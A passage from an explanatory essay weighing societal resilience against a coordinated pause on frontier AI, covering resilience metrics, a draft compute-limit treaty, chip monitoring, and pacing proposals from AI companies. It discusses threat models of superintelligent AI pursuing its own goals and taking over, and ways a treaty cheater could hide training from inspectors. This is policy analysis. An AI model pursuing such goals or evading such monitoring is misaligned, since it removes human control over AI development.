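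He illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's. He gives no amounts, but suppose that AI brings each country benefits of $100 billion a year, and that the runner-up starts three years late. The result depends heavily on how large the costs are:

| Winner's annual costs | Winner's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | When the runner-up pulls ahead |
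|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | After 243 years |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $52.5 billion | After 63 years |
| $90 billion | $10 billion | $14.5 billion | After about 10 years |
| $104 billion | −$4 billion | $1.2 billion | Already ahead when it starts |

Jackson's argument is therefore strong if AI causes nearly as much damage as it does good, but weak if the damage is modest. He accepts that resilience matters less in milder scenarios, and that incidents so far have cost relatively little. The calculation also assumes that costs stay constant and that the winner can't use its lead to keep others from catching up.

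Jackson found that the national AI strategies of the United States and China mention managing risk but do not treat it as a source of advantage. Presenting it as one could win over officials who care more about competition than about safety. But a country that seeks an advantage has most reason to pay for defenses it can keep to itself, such as backups for its own power grid. It has less reason to repair software that its rivals also use, unless it expects disasters abroad to spread. Competition might therefore lead countries to fund national defenses but underfund the most widely shared ones.

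### Measuring whether it works

Funders need some way to tell whether their money is making people safer. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt methods that governments use for natural disasters. They sort measurements of a country into three groups:

- Vulnerability is how exposed the country is to begin with. Measures include its reliance on digital services and the health of its population.
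- Coping capacity is what it can do during and just after a shock. Measures include how quickly organizations install patches and how much medicine the country has in storage.
- Adaptive capacity is what it is doing to reduce future harm, such as training security workers or screening DNA orders.

A developer could use the results to decide where a model needs stronger safeguards, and a government could use them to choose what to fund. Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They found several likely weaknesses, including emergency medical supplies, DNA screening and basic security practices in government. But they could not easily tell whether Australia was well enough prepared, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources only ranked countries against each other, and all of those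 countries could be badly prepared.

Rankings can also mislead. The Global Health Security Index, one of the sources for Australia, rated the United States the best-prepared country in 2019. The United States then recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. This suggests that a country can have laboratories and plans without using them well. Death counts also depend on population, age and record-keeping, so they don't show that the index is useless.

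*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* applies the same three groups to companies that deploy AI agents. It defines 16 indicators, such as whether a company can quickly halt its agents, whether it reports incidents publicly, and whether it repairs the harm its agents cause. A company that puts agents into many essential services scores as adding to society's vulnerability, even if it manages its own risks well.

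The paper tests the indicators on Microsoft, using 142 passages from 21 public documents. The documents gave the most coverage to areas where resilience also helps sell products, such as security software and tools for controlling what an agent may access. They gave less to duties to shut agents down in an emergency, compensation for people harmed by agents, and public reporting of incidents. This pattern makes commercial sense, but the evidence covers one company and only what it chose to publish. Microsoft may have measures it hasn't described, and it may carry out some of the described ones badly. No one has yet tested whether companies that score well on these indicators have fewer or less serious incidents.

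Neither framework would help a minister decide whether spending another $100 million on respirators or on hospital computers would save more lives. Gandhi and colleagues also left out loss of control, because they thought the concept was not yet defined well enough to measure. And a list of indicators can't easily show whether several defenses would fail together.

Some narrower measures are more useful, such as SecureBio's three-day target, which anyone can check by timing a sample. A city could hide harmless genetic material in its sewage to see whether a monitoring laboratory detects it, and a hospital could run an unannounced drill to time how long it takes to restore its records. Such tests show whether a defense works in an ordinary emergency, but they reveal less about how it would perform during several attacks at once or against an attacker who had studied it.

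Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens isn't much help for estimating the risk either. If a country goes ten years without one, the risk could still have been as high as 26% a year, since at that level the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 5% (0.74^10).

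## How does resilience compare with a coordinated pause?

A donor with $10 million could buy reusable respirators for about 330,000 essential workers, or pay people to campaign for a coordinated pause. In a coordinated pause, all the main developers or states agree to halt or limit frontier AI development, and their compliance is verified. Respirators would protect people after someone released an engineered virus, whereas a pause might prevent anyone from building an AI system that could design such a virus.

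Most people who want a pause doubt that any preparation would be enough against an AI far more capable than the people defending themselves. They don't object to resilience measures such as respirators.

### The argument for stopping

*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, because computers that learn to do a task usually end up doing it far better than people. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one. A superintelligent AI would probably pursue goals of its own, and developers don't know how to make sure those goals are the right ones. MIRI expects that building such a system with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction.

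Two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
- US National Project: the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere.
- Light-Touch: private companies continue with little government interference.
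- Threat of Sabotage: countries hold back because rivals threaten to sabotage their projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

They rate how much of each major risk remains in each scenario:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
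| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The Light-Touch scenario is the closest to fast, unregulated development, and Barnett and Scher call it "extremely unsafe." Companies would race to build systems they can't control, and would probably release highly capable models that terrorists could download. Buterin's answer is to invest heavily in defense, but Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

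The ratings are their own judgments. Their point about biology is serious, because an attacker has to release a disease only once, while defenders may have to protect much of the population to make the outbreak shrink. The point applies less well to software, where defenders may eventually find and fix most of the flaws.

Barnett and Scher also doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. That may be right, but more government involvement could lead to a national race instead of a halt. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is hard to implement and isn't a complete strategy, because researchers would still have to learn how to build advanced AI safely, which might take decades.

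Some proponents of a coordinated pause want to build the capacity to halt AI development before governments agree on when to use it. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today could still want governments to be able to order one.

### What inspectors would look for

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its governing council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses, or under pressure from sanctions.

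The treaty would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs:

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that amount. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers couldn't train bigger ones.

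Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies make them. The members would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

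Suppose that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A hidden group of 16 would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one:

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

A small secret project would therefore be slow. But researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a permitted model would match one that would have needed 27 times as much computing power at the start. So Scher and colleagues would also ban some research on AI methods. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work on an idea with just a notebook, leaving inspectors nothing like chips to count.

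### A national ban and a soft pause

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

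An American ban would not be a coordinated pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. A national law could still help start negotiations, because other countries would have less reason to think the United States wanted only its rivals to stop.

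Buterin's proposal in *d/acc* is milder. If making people liable for the harm their AI does weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would contain a device that lets them run only if they receive three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. Home computers would be unaffected.

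Building the device into chips would do little harm to developers until someone used it. Buterin thinks the extra time could be very valuable, because people accomplish far more in a year when they are preparing for war than when they are complacent. But existing chips don't have the device, and unless owners could add it, it would take years to replace enough chips for the signing bodies to control most of the world's computing power.

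A soft pause is also meant to be temporary, because Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. He wants the pause to give people time to build defenses, whereas MIRI wants a halt to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

### What the companies have offered

Some leading developers now also want to slow down. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

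In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his support. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

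In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

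The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to improve protection against theft, which is useful even if capabilities arrive on schedule.

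Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this idea with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
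| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

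A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from the same group's modeling, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also assume that companies maintain the waiting period through many generations of models.

Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, and none of these measures comes close. For the water company that needs three years to replace its control computers, a delay of 126 days would reduce the exposed time from 24 months to about 20. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

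OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

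OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had met a safety goal.

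Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put all its resources into reinforcement learning, making its model more dangerous while still complying with the limit.

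A bigger weakness of OpenAI's proposal is that it sets no numbers or penalties, so companies could decide for themselves that their safeguards were good enough to move on to the next limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since rival companies seldom publish such data, and a shared measure would help a government that wanted to set a binding limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the world needs predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies.

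### Could countries agree to a pause?

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed treaty doesn't exist. The United States and China distrust each other, and either could gain a military advantage by cheating. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a similar conclusion about an earlier proposal from Anthropic. They said a pause would work only if leading laboratories in both countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped.

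Supporters answer that political will can change quickly. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though that is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers. Rivals have allowed inspections before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to agreements on these missiles as a loose model.

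The missile treaty lasted for more than 30 years, and an AI pause of that length would leave time for a great deal of safety research. But missiles are easier to recognize than training runs, and neither side had to give up possible cures for diseases or large profits to limit them.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause its own research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead. Amodei and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz are less worried about falling behind during a moderate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting China's access to chips. These measures might protect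 a lead of several months, but probably not if the pause lasted several years.

### Could someone cheat?

Smugglers may have moved $3 billion worth of chips to China. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that would buy about 96,000 chips, which could reach the treaty's upper limit in about three hours, so controls that miss that many chips could not enforce a halt.

However, those smugglers were supplying a country that wanted the chips, but under the treaty, China would help look for them. A data center with 96,000 chips also uses more than 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from spies and satellites. A cheater could divide the chips among thousands of small sites, but connecting the sites over the internet would slow the training.

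The evidence is weaker for a halt that lasts decades. In *d/acc*, Buterin criticizes an earlier California bill for tying its rules to the cost of training, because DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for about $6 million. A treaty that limits computing power has the same problem, so its members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict more research. Armies are another worry because governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

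### What would people lose?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a pause would probably cause other people to die before a cure arrives. Suppose that new AI systems would save 5 million lives a year. A two-year pause would then cause 10 million deaths, and a 20-year halt 100 million. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, a 0.12% chance of human extinction would cause about 10 million expected deaths, and a 1.2% chance about 100 million.

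Someone who believes a halt would reduce the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points should therefore accept even the long halt, while someone who thinks the reduction is only half a point should accept only the short pause. The treaty would reduce the loss somewhat by keeping existing AI available for medicine and other work. A soft pause would be worse in this respect while it lasted, because it would take away most of the computing power people use to run AI as well as train it.

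### Who would hold the switch?

A body that can stop AI development everywhere would have great power, and its members might use it for their own ends. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose council would be dominated by two governments. Those governments could call research dangerous because it threatened them politically. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the current path is riskier.

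A pause could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If customers could keep using existing models and nobody could train a new one above the limit, newcomers would have no legal way to catch up. Critics of the employees' statement raised a similar worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Competitors that agree to slow down may also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

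Buterin would reduce the danger by applying the same rule to everyone and requiring several independent bodies to sign. He objects to plans in which the United States wins the race and then forces China to accept limits. He would have each body's signature be necessary to keep the chips running, so any of them could shut the chips down by refusing, and might demand something in return for signing.

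Resilience carries a similar risk mainly where it relies on AI that hunts rogue systems across the world.

### The two strategies side by side

| | Resilience | Coordinated pause |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Misuse and rogue AI that defenses can withstand, including attacks with existing models | New systems, including ones too capable for any defense |
| Cooperation needed | Little for a hospital's backups, more for shared defenses | The United States and China at first, then nearly every country |
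| Speed | Days for a software patch, years for new equipment | Unknown time to negotiate, then perhaps months to take full effect |
| Main costs | Equipment, staff and practice | Delayed benefits, inspections and lost business |
| If it fails | More attacks succeed, and a powerful enough AI could still cause extinction | A cheater may take the lead, and people may be unprepared |

A pause wouldn't remove models that people have already downloaded. A criminal with a capable open-weight model would still have it after the pause began, so hospitals would still need to fix their software.

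Resilience is also easier to build in parts. Equipping half of a city's hospitals protects some patients, while a treaty that covers half of the leading developers may just let the other half take the lead. A partial pause can still help, because it leaves fewer projects to monitor and the first countries to stop could offer others better terms for joining.

Many resilience measures will be useful even if AI never causes a catastrophe, whereas a pause would have few benefits if the danger turned out to be imaginary. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, no combination of resilience measures, such as respirators and backups, could substitute for a pause.

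### A simple model of the choice

A simple formula can help to compare the two strategies:

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b·(1 − f)

Here R is the chance of an AI catastrophe, and p is the chance of a lasting pause. If people do nothing more to prepare, the risk is a with a lasting pause and b without one. Resilience removes a share f of the risk when there is no pause. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

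If p is 0.1, a is 0.05, b is 0.2 and f is 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 16.7%. Raising f to 0.15 cuts that risk by 0.9 percentage points, while raising p to 0.15 instead cuts it by 0.65 points.

Now suppose that b is 0.9 and a is 0.1, which is closer to MIRI's view, and that the same effort could raise f by only half a point because little would work against a superintelligent attacker:

| | First case | Second case |
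|---|---|---|
| Risk at the start | 16.7% | 73.9% |
| Risk after more work on resilience | 15.8% | 73.5% |
| Risk after p rises by five points | 16.05% | 70.35% |

In the second case, working toward a pause reduces the risk by almost nine times as much as working on resilience. The comparison depends mostly on how far the same money and effort can move f or p. The higher stakes alone don't explain the reversal, because if resilience could still add five points to f, it would cut the risk by 4.05 points, compared with 3.55 for the pause.

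People who expect superintelligence soon have reason to think they can't move f very far. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a median of perhaps early 2028 if nothing slows development. Jurkovic thinks that in many possible futures, avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or very aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He wants most nontechnical people in AI safety to lobby AI companies or California's government, or the federal government if there is a much worse incident than the one at Hugging Face. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

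If AI progresses very quickly, there would be too little time to put most new resilience equipment in place and very little time to negotiate a pause with China. If neither approach can make much headway, the comparison depends on which has the better chance of succeeding. Someone who expects slower progress has more time for both.

The formula also omits the benefit of resilience during a pause, when people would still have existing models. If resilience removed the same share of risk during a pause, raising f by five points in the first example would cut the total risk by about 0.93 points instead of 0.9. R also counts all catastrophes equally, although a pause might be far better at preventing extinction and resilience far better at preventing an attack that kills a million people.

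### Does preparing for no pause make one less likely?

Some supporters of a pause worry that planning for a world without one makes a pause less likely. Politicians may feel they have dealt with AI once they have paid for better hospital security, and companies can point to the same spending when they argue against limits. Work on air filters also occupies talented people who could be working on a treaty. If enough experts call a pause hopeless, fewer people will try to bring one about.

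In the first case, the formula implies that each percentage point added to f would have to lower p by about 1.4 points to cancel the gain. A program that raised f from 10% to 15% would do more harm than good only if it cut the chance of a lasting pause from 10% to less than 2.5%. Buying respirators seems unlikely to reduce it that much.

The worry is much more reasonable in the second case. Adding half a point to f would be useless if p fell from 10% to about 9.4%. People who think that way should be careful about any program a company might use as an excuse, even if the program works.

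Nobody has measured whether preparing for an AI disaster makes a government less willing to limit the danger. It could make a government more willing, because officials who practice for a disaster may take the danger more seriously. In 1961 President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare fallout shelters, and two years later his government signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain banning nuclear tests except underground. One example can't show whether the shelters helped or hindered the talks, but it does show that a country can prepare for a danger while also agreeing to limit it.

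Some preparations would also help a pause. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Governments could use these figures to prepare for emergencies and to check whether a company had really slowed down. Incident reports and knowing where AI chips are would also serve both purposes. A funder who worries about undermining a pause could fund these first.

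How people describe resilience can also affect whether it undermines a pause. A mayor can buy backup generators in case a treaty fails without claiming that it will. But a company that cites its donations to hospitals as a reason to drop a bill is using resilience to argue against a pause, even if the donations do good.

### Using a pause to build defenses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He would now use it mainly for alignment research. Buterin would use it to build defenses, many of which need more time.

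If a pause added 24 months to the water company's 12-month buffer, the company could finish its 36-month upgrade in time, but only if it started at once:

exposed time = delay before starting + upgrade time − buffer − pause

If a country waited a year to see whether the pause would hold, it would be exposed for 12 months (12 + 36 − 12 − 24). A country that stops preparing because it has signed a treaty could therefore lose much of the treaty's benefit.

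In the first case of the formula, the risk without a lasting pause is 18% (0.2 × 0.9). If a two-year pause gives people time to raise f from 0.1 to 0.3, the risk after it ends is 14%. If nobody uses the two years, the risk is still 18% but comes later. It could even be higher if chip factories kept running during the pause, because developers would restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

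The kind of pause also matters to defenders, because much of their work now depends on AI. Under Buterin's soft pause, a search for software flaws that now takes a day might take 10 to 100 days, unless defenders got first claim on the remaining computing power. MIRI's treaty would let them keep using existing models at full speed while nobody trained better ones for attackers to use.

Defenses that depend on construction and training would gain the most from a pause. Builders could install far-ultraviolet lamps in schools and hospitals, drug companies could test prototype vaccines, and power companies could teach new workers to run substations by hand. But two more years wouldn't help a hospital that can't afford to replace its old computers unless someone also gave it the money.
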